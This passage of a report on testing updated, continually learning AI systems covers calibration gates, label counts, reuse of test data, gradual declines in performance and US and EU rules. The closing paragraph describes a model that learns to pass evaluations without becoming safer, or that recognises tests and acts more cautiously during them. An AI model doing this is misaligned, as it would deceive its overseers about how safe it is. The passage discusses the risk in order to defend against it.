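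*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) applies a similar distinction to a model that forecasts the scores of a self-modifying agent. It splits the forecaster's mean squared error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + centred squared error

A forecaster that is always 5 points too high has a bias of 5 and a centred error of 0, so subtracting 5 corrects it completely. A forecaster that is 5 points too high half the time and 5 points too low the other half has no bias but a centred error of 25, which no offset can reduce. The gate accepts a new forecaster only if that forecaster lowers the overall loss without increasing the centred error.

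Overall AUROC can also stay almost the same when accuracy falls among the answers that matter most. This happened with the most confident fifth of answers in the five-round self-training experiment described earlier. The gate therefore needs a separate limit on the error rate above the action threshold.

### How many labels the test needs

Average confidence requires no labels, so nearly all the uncertainty about the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from the accuracy. If a is the accuracy and d is the desired margin of error at 95% confidence, the number of labels is about

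n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / d²

At 80% accuracy, estimating the gap to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 labels, and to within 2 points about 1,540. The developer needs that many for each group, so eight tasks would take about 2,000 and 12,300 labels respectively, not counting the calibration set. A product with a new version every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, would need about 7,400 test labels a day for a single group at the 2-point margin.

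Showing that a gap is below 5 points takes more labels than estimating it to within 5 points. Suppose a candidate passes only if the whole 95% interval for its gap lies within 5 points of zero. With 250 labels, the interval extends almost 5 points either side of the estimate, so even a perfectly calibrated candidate would nearly always fail. With 1,000 labels, it would pass about 95% of the time. If the developer instead blocked a candidate only when the whole interval lay outside the limit, a candidate with a true gap of 8 points would pass about 78% of the time with 250 labels.

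Checking the most confident answers also takes many labels, because errors there should be rare. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a developer needs a sample of 299 answers with no errors, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time, so a practical test needs a larger sample that allows a few errors. The developer can at least select these answers before labelling them, because their confidence is already known.

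AUROC is hard to measure precisely too. With 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04. Running the old and new versions on the same examples gives a more precise comparison, because examples that are hard for both largely cancel out.

Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, calculated how much pairing can save. They wanted to confirm that an update had not lowered an old skill's success rate by more than 5 points, as one of three simultaneous comparisons that shared a 5% error allowance. If the old and updated versions succeed and fail on exactly the same cases, a method that uses only the range of possible scores needs 4,229 pairs per comparison, while one that counts disagreements needs 117. The counting method works for any yes-or-no result, including whether a version acted on a wrong answer, which a confidence threshold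 is supposed to prevent. The saving shrinks when the versions often disagree, as they may after a large update.

A gate with too few labels can also block most of the progress. Ma and Wu simulated a simple robot that learned to push different objects, and allowed 2,000 trial runs to check each update. The gate based on disagreements accepted no harmful updates, but it missed 60.4% of the opportunities to adopt a good one. With this gate, the robot's final success rate was 59.6%, compared with 31.4% if it never updated and 100% if it accepted every update trained with examples of earlier tasks. The gate based on the range of scores accepted nothing. In a separate comparison on a fixed series of updates, increasing the allowance to 20,000 runs raised the number accepted by the disagreement-based gate from 81 to 229 out of 256.

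If labels arrive too slowly to test every version, label-free entropy matching can serve as a stopgap between full checks.

### Choosing and judging on the same data

Developers often train several candidates and submit the best one. If they choose and test it on the same examples, it will look better than it is, just as the action with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated.

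For conformal prediction, this voids the coverage guarantee. With 200 calibration examples and a 90% target, the real coverage of one fitted threshold varies by about 2.1 percentage points. Suppose a developer fits thresholds for ten equally good candidates and picks the one with the smallest sets. That will be the one whose threshold is too low by chance. If the errors were independent, its expected coverage would be

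90 − 1.54 × 2.1 ≈ 86.8%

Versions of the same model make similar errors, so the loss would usually be smaller, but the worst case is harder to rule out. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) discusses an earlier bound by Yang and Kuchibhotla that guarantees only about 79% coverage with ten candidates and 200 examples.

The simplest remedy is to make the choice on one set of examples and fit the threshold on another, which leaves fewer examples for each. Liang and colleagues avoid the split by including the new input in the selection procedure, which restores the guarantee. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) gives a method for recalibrating after the choice if the choice didn't use the calibration data.

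The problem is common in ordinary model updates. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested updates that changed a classifier's decision threshold or combined it with other models, using 76 real datasets and clinical tasks plus a set of synthetic ones. When a rule accepted every apparent gain, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on separate data, depending on the collection of datasets. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, the figure was 38% to 64%.

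BRIDGE divides the labelled data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this so that each part is used for testing once. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds half a point. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. Other rules that chose and tested updates on separate data had rates of 0% to 3%, so most of the benefit probably comes from that separation.

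BRIDGE works only with measures based on a model's final answers, such as how many cases it classifies correctly. An update that changed a model's confidence without changing its answers would appear to have no effect. A developer could adapt the method by recording whether the system acts on each case, but Sunaryono didn't test this.

### Reusing a test set and sharing an error budget

A separate test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each result influences what the developer tries next. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who tried 50 modifications to a model, testing each on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every modification made it worse. The developer saw only whether each modification passed.

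A gate that tested every attempt at the 10% significance level approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, its test results indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

Reporting only pass or fail limits how much a developer can learn about the test set, but it doesn't remove the need for a correction. The developer may choose each new candidate based on earlier results, so 15 rounds allow for 32,767 possible candidates. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among them is valid but very strict. In a second simulation, where most updates were useful, only two of 15 passed on average under this rule.

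Feng and colleagues instead pass a successful candidate's share of the allowance on to later tests, and some of their methods also account for how similar the versions are. These methods approved between 4.5 and 5.5 updates on average while still controlling the error rate. The best of them produced a final model with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 under equal division.

They also tried something close to a recalibration gate, on a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care. Each new version had to improve AUROC and keep its average prediction within 5 percentage points of the true rate, on a reused test set of 500 admissions. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but the differences were smaller. A limit on the average prediction is a weak check on calibration because overestimates for some patients can cancel out underestimates for others.

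Fresh test data prevent a developer from fitting the test set, but false approvals still accumulate: if 50 bad candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 92% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore give update number r an error allowance of

δ(r) = 6δ / (π²r²)

where δ is the total allowance for the life of the system. The sum of 1/r² over all r is π²/6, so the shares add up to δ however many updates there are. With δ at 5%, the first update gets 3.0% and the tenth gets 0.03%.

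This increases the number of labels needed, but the growth slows over successive updates. At 80% accuracy and a 2-point margin, the first update needs about 1,900 labels, the tenth about 5,200 and the hundredth about 8,700.

Sun and colleagues tested their method on two AI agents, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing improvements over ten rounds. One agent judged whether two drug products deliver the same dose to the body, and the other decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app. The false positive rate was supposed to stay below 5%. Without the method, it reached 9.8% for the first agent and 18.3% for the second. With the method, the rates were at most 4.5% and 4.4%, and the agents' ability to detect real effects was 82% and 96% of what the best valid updates would have given them.

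The researchers could simulate as many new cases with known answers as they needed to test these agents. Most deployed systems lack this advantage. The operators of a medical or legal system, for example, would usually have to pay experts to label each new test case.

### Small declines that add up

A gate usually allows some slack, because small differences are hard to measure. If it compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates a 1-point loss, ten updates could lower performance by 10 points without any of them failing. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep.

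Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated such a gate in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Their diagnostic model started with a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity of about 0.79. Each proposed update lost 2.5 percentage points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the gate tolerated a loss of 5 points. When the gate compared each update only with the current version, it approved about nine updates, and both measures fell to about 0.72. When it compared each update with every version approved so far, both measures stayed near 0.78.

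Comparing candidates only with the first version limits how far performance can fall below that version, but it can let later gains disappear. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the proposed updates improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A gate that used only the first version ended with a sensitivity of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the gate that used all approved versions. Ma and Wu give a more extreme hypothetical case, in which a robot's success rate rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%, which is still within 5 points of the first version's rate.

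Their solution is to keep a fixed reference version and replace it only when test data show that a new one is at least as good. A version approved only under the allowance for small losses goes into service but doesn't become the reference, so those losses can't add up. Small improvements may be too hard to confirm, in which case the reference stays the same and later versions could lose them.

*OmniPilot* (2026) describes a working system whose gate lacks this protection. The system predicts how fast language models will run on different computer clusters, and accepts a new prediction model if its error is at most half a percentage point higher than the current one's. In the one update the paper reports, the average error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%. That increase is small, but 20 such updates would double the error.

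Calibration is easier to protect than accuracy or AUROC because it has fixed targets. A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration gap of zero, and a conformal threshold has a stated coverage target. A gate can therefore apply the same calibration and coverage limits to every version, and it needs a reference version only for the other measures.

### Calibration data that no longer match current use

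The developer can update the examples while keeping the same reference version. If users' questions have changed since the developer collected the calibration set, a candidate may pass the gate with old questions but be overconfident on new ones. The developer should regularly draw and label a random sample of recent cases, then run both the candidate and the reference version on it. If the new cases are harder, both versions will do worse, so the comparison remains fair.

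Recalibrating on very recent data can also make calibration worse. Liu applied two standard corrections to three click-prediction models, fitting them on data from the six hours before each test period. Platt scaling adjusts the slope and offset of the model's logits, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. Each refit used at least 600,000 examples, but ECE still increased in about a third of cases.

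In the worst case, ECE rose from 0.005 to 0.011. The model had predicted too few clicks the previous evening, so the correction raised its predictions. But the next day it was already predicting too many. More examples from the same evening wouldn't have helped.

Using 12 hours of data reduced harmful refits from 13–17 out of 36 to 3–5. A 5% sample spread over those 12 hours gave nearly the same benefit, so the variety of hours mattered more than the number of examples. But extending the period to 24 hours increased harmful refits to 9–11. Liu could not fully explain this, and the data covered only ten days, so an operator should test several periods.

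Liu also tried a simple gate that refitted the model only when ECE on recent data was above a cut-off. Liu chose the cut-off on one series of four test days and applied it to a second series that started a day later, so the two shared three days. On the second series, the gate's average ECE was 0.0082, compared with 0.0083 for never refitting, 0.0081 for always using isotonic regression and 0.0075 for always using Platt scaling. Recent ECE correlated only weakly with the next day's ECE (about 0.39). The models' ECEs were already about 0.01 or less, so a gate had little to improve. A gate might do better after an update that caused a large shift in confidence.

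A gate can test a version only on past data. In one of Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations, the ranking of the versions kept changing, and updates that looked good on past data often did worse later. The model's average sensitivity was 0.69 with their strictest gate and 0.71 with no updates.

Feng's 2020 method adds the option to abstain, which could mean passing a case to a person. It divides the predictions among the approved versions and the abstention option, and adjusts their shares as new labelled data arrive. If conditions change gradually, the average loss can't exceed the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin. In tests, the method abstained more when performance dropped often and approved updates faster when the data were stable. It needs a new batch of correct labels in every round, so it can't run on the model's own answers.

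## Should an updated model have to pass a gate before it acts?

Requiring an updated model to pass a test before it acts stops some bad updates but delays all the good ones. A company or regulator considering this requirement has to weigh the errors the test would prevent against the errors a better model would have prevented during the delay.

### Arguments for a requirement

The most general argument for a gate is that a test result applies only to the version tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. After six months, the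 test report no longer describes the deployed model.

Measurements of confidence go out of date in the same way, and the fine-tuning and self-training experiments described earlier showed that accuracy checks can miss the change. An operator who tests only accuracy before each release could keep approving updates that inflate confidence.

Repairing calibration also takes little work once labelled examples exist. In the first section's worked example, changing the temperature removed all 160 extra errors. Most of the work of meeting a requirement would therefore be collecting labels, which some developers already do for other reasons.

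A voluntary check may not be enough, because a developer who skips it can release sooner. Customers would struggle to notice that it was skipped, since nobody can tell from a single answer whether 90% confidence was justified.

### Objections and replies

Many systems don't get labels in time to test an update before it acts. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Centre on Regulation in Europe, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates each surgical patient's risk of dying within 30 days. Nobody can confirm that a patient survived until the 30 days are over, so a weekly update could not be tested on that week's patients.

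A gate can test the new version on the records of earlier patients if they resemble today's patients and the old version's warnings didn't change their outcomes. If the warnings saved lives, the records are biased, and waiting longer doesn't correct them. A strict requirement could then encourage developers to test against whatever labels they have, including the model's own answers, and such tests can make a failing system look reliable.

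A stronger reply is that a system shouldn't act alone on confidence that nobody can check. This is persuasive when a developer wants to give a system new powers, but less so for a routine update to a system that already acts alone, because the old version's confidence may be just as hard to check.

Delaying an update can also do harm, because the old version isn't always safer. In the replay of children's emergency visits described earlier, a model retrained every week was better calibrated than one that never changed. A fair gate would therefore compare the candidate with the version that would otherwise stay in use. Some updates, such as a fix for a security detector that is missing a new attack, may be too urgent to wait for even that comparison. A rule could let the developer release these updates first but require testing within a few days.

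The third objection is that good calibration doesn't make an action safe. Suppose an agent deletes files whenever it is 99% confident that nobody needs them, and it is right 99% of the time. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but one deletion in a hundred is a mistake. If a wrong deletion does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, deleting is worthwhile only above a confidence of about 99.9%. Some actions are wrong at any level of confidence. For example, CodeBot shouldn't write malware, even if it is perfectly calibrated about whether the malware would work.

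Supporters of a gate can accept this objection. A 99.9% threshold protects the files only if answers above it are right that often, so the threshold needs testing along with the other safeguards. But the objection does mean that passing a calibration test doesn't show a system is safe in general. It also means that a sensible requirement would cover only systems that use their confidence to make decisions, since others would gain little from the test.

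Recalibrating one system can harm others that use its output. In CERRE's hospital, the system that estimates surgical risk passes its scores to other systems, including one that monitors ward patients for deterioration and applies tighter alert thresholds to those in a higher risk class. The supplier then recalibrates the first system on a larger, more recent group of patients, which improves its accuracy for the elderly. The ward system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

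Suppose the first system used to overstate risk, and the ward system applies tight monitoring thresholds to patients who score above 20%. If recalibration correctly lowers some patients' scores from 25% to 18%, they get looser monitoring although their condition is the same. A gate that tested only the first system would approve the update. The hospital would have to test the connected systems together, or keep giving the ward system scores on the old scale until someone refitted its thresholds.

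### What a gate is worth

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and 5% of its updates are bad. Each bad update adds 160 errors a day, as in the first section's example, and the operator takes five days to detect it. A perfect gate would save, on average,

0.05 × 160 × 5 = 40 errors per update

A one-day test is worth the wait only if releasing an average update a day earlier would prevent fewer than 40 errors. If an average update lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points, waiting a day allows 20 extra errors, so the test is worthwhile. If it lowers the rate by 5 points, waiting allows 50, and it is better to release updates immediately.

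The five-day delay is based on a fairly light audit. In the original example, the bad update raised the error rate among the system's own actions from 10% to 22%. The betting test described in the section on monitoring needs about 50 labels to detect a rise of that size, which takes five days if auditors check 10 decisions a day. If they checked 50 a day, detection would take about one day, and the gate would prevent only 8 errors per update.

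Real gates also make mistakes. Suppose one catches 80% of bad updates but wrongly blocks 10% of good ones for a further ten days. Another option is to skip the gate and give each new version a tenth of the cases for five days, with all ten daily audits on those cases. The table compares the average results per update under these policies when each good update prevents 20 errors a day.

| Policy | Errors added by bad updates | Errors good updates would have prevented | Total | Total if errors from bad updates count tenfold |
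|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once, 10 audits a day | 40 | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| Release at once, 50 audits a day | 8 | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Perfect gate, one-day wait | 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Imperfect gate, one-day wait | 8 | 38 | 46 | 118 |
| A tenth of cases for five days | 4 | 86 | 90 | 126 |

If all errors are equally serious, the imperfect gate does slightly more harm than having no gate, and heavier auditing works better than even the perfect gate. The extra 40 audits a day produce 1,000 labels in 25 days, about as many as a gate needs to reliably pass a well-calibrated candidate at a 5-point limit. An operator who updates once a month might do better to use those labels for monitoring.

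The result is different in the last column, which counts errors from a bad update ten times as much because they fall on cases that a person used to check and so may be more serious. With this weighting, the perfect gate is clearly the best policy, and the imperfect gate is far better than immediate release with light auditing. A gate requirement is therefore easier to defend for a system that prescribes drugs than for one that suggests code.

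The result also depends on the share of bad updates, which operators rarely know. If 1% of updates were bad, a perfect gate would save 8 errors per update with the lighter audit. An operator could estimate the share by running the gate for several months without letting it block anything, then checking whether the versions it would have rejected did worse in use.

When labels arrive slowly, a gate is more valuable because bad updates take longer to detect. But the gate must also wait longer for labels or rely on older cases.

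### Alternatives to a gate

Continuous correction, such as adaptive conformal inference, lets a new version act immediately and adjusts its thresholds as true answers arrive. This approach suits systems that receive true answers within seconds or minutes and can tolerate a few early mistakes. It would be a poor choice for rare, irreversible actions, because it responds only after errors have happened.

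The operator could also run the full test only on updates that noticeably change the model. To find them, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same stored inputs and compares their outputs, which needs no labels. In the first section's example, the share of predictions above the 0.8 threshold rose from 60% to 100%, so this comparison would easily have triggered a full test.

The comparison should cover answers as well as confidences. The first section also described an update that spread the errors evenly over both groups without changing any confidence. The distribution of confidences would look normal after that update, but at least 144 of the 1,000 answers must have changed. A third safeguard is to compare each candidate with the last version that passed a full test, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed. Comparing versions can't detect a change in the world that makes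 both wrong, so the operator still needs some labels from live cases.

The operator can also limit what an untested version may do alone. A strict rule would let it act only when the old version would have acted and given the same answer. Every unsupervised mistake would then be one the old version would also have made. In the worked example, the system would still take 600 actions and make 60 errors, and the other 400 cases would go to a person as before.

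This rule needs no labels, which makes it attractive while a test is pending. However, the operator has to run both versions, and users get little benefit from the update until the limit ends. The rule works best when there are few possible answers. Two versions of a coding agent may solve the same problem correctly with different code, and someone would have to decide whether the two solutions count as the same.

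### US guidance on medical devices

The closest thing to an official gate is the predetermined change control plan, which US law has recognised for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer describes its planned updates and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then release updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application for each one.

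The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain. It covers both automatic and manual updates. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that manufacturers limit how far the device may change.

Much of the recommended procedure resembles a recalibration gate. The manufacturer keeps test data away from the people and processes that develop the model, and sets acceptance criteria in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, which helps catch small declines that add up. If an update fails for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve, it records the failure and doesn't release the update. The guidance also raises the problem of reusing test data and the question of whether there is a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

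The guidance isn't binding, but a plan the FDA has authorised has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device under US law, and may need a new application. If the plan includes a recalibration test, that test becomes compulsory in practice.

The recommendations on performance evaluation don't mention calibration. They leave the choice of measures to the manufacturer, subject to the FDA's review. One hypothetical example is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original's. Testing for both would catch many stale alarm thresholds, because a threshold that no longer suits the model changes the false-alarm rate, the sensitivity, or both. It wouldn't show whether about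 30% of patients with a displayed risk of 30% became unstable.

The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same basic parts: planned changes, test methods and an assessment of the changes' impact. When the 2024 version appeared, experience with devices that keep learning was still lacking. According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official told an advisory committee in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, although it had authorised change control plans for other AI devices.

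### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and providers to declare how accurate the systems are and which metrics they used. Systems that keep learning must also be designed to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

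This last duty would apply fairly naturally to the hospital model described earlier, whose warnings alter the records it learns from, and arguably to the classifier that trains on its own predictions. But Article 15 doesn't mention calibration, so a provider could declare a calibration measure alongside accuracy but doesn't have to.

High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a learning system doesn't need one for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This is much like the American approach, though Article 43 doesn't specify a test that each new version must pass or mention calibration.

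CERRE stresses that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers can therefore choose how broadly to define those limits at the start. A provider that wrote a recalibration procedure into its documentation could probably keep updating within those limits without a new assessment.

Some cases remain unclear, such as another of CERRE's examples, in which a personnel department uses a settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. This could change the system's risks even though nobody has changed its code or training data. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the guidelines include numerical performance thresholds where feasible, and a calibration limit could be one of them.

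The duties in Article 15 don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their starting date at 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. It didn't postpone Article 43, which covers conformity assessments, but an assessment has little to check until the requirements apply.

The Act also makes an exception for systems already on the market by those dates. Its high-risk rules will generally apply to them only if their design later changes significantly. A provider might argue that routine learning changes the weights but not the design. If that argument held, an old system could keep learning without being subject to the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

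### Developers' practice and the Oxford proposals

Neither the US guidance nor these EU articles require developers of general-purpose models to publish calibration results for every release. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the training that turned the base model into a chat model made its calibration worse, but one such comparison doesn't establish what developers routinely report now. Cursor's account of its Composer updates doesn't mention testing the model's confidence.

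The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed four responses to continual learning in January 2026 and acknowledged that none was fully developed. One of them, drift bounds, would keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far. The distance is hard to choose because nobody can reliably predict a loss of coverage from how far the weights have moved. A bound on changes in answers and confidences would probably be more useful.

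The second proposal is to log what a model learns during deployment. This would help investigators work out why confidence changed, especially if the log also recorded each version's temperature and thresholds. The log would also make gaps in the feedback easier to find, such as the failed tool calls that Cursor had been discarding.

A third approach is to separate the stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from the components that learn. For calibration, this could mean moving the rule that decides when the model acts outside its weights, so that an update can't alter it. But a fixed threshold stays reliable only while a given confidence score corresponds to the same probability of being correct, so the developer would still need to test the rule and the updated model together.

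Under the fourth proposal, continuous certification, regulators would monitor models in real time instead of approving them once. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also wants evaluation reports to state how long their results remain valid. For calibration, a limit on the number of updates may be more informative than a date, since a model like Composer can change several times a day.

If a model learns from its interactions with evaluators, constant evaluation may teach it to pass the tests without becoming safer, or to recognise a test and behave more cautiously during it. A developer can reduce the first risk by testing a frozen copy and keeping the test questions and results out of the training data. The model may still recognise tests that resemble ones it has seen elsewhere, so the developer should also audit a random sample of ordinary cases.
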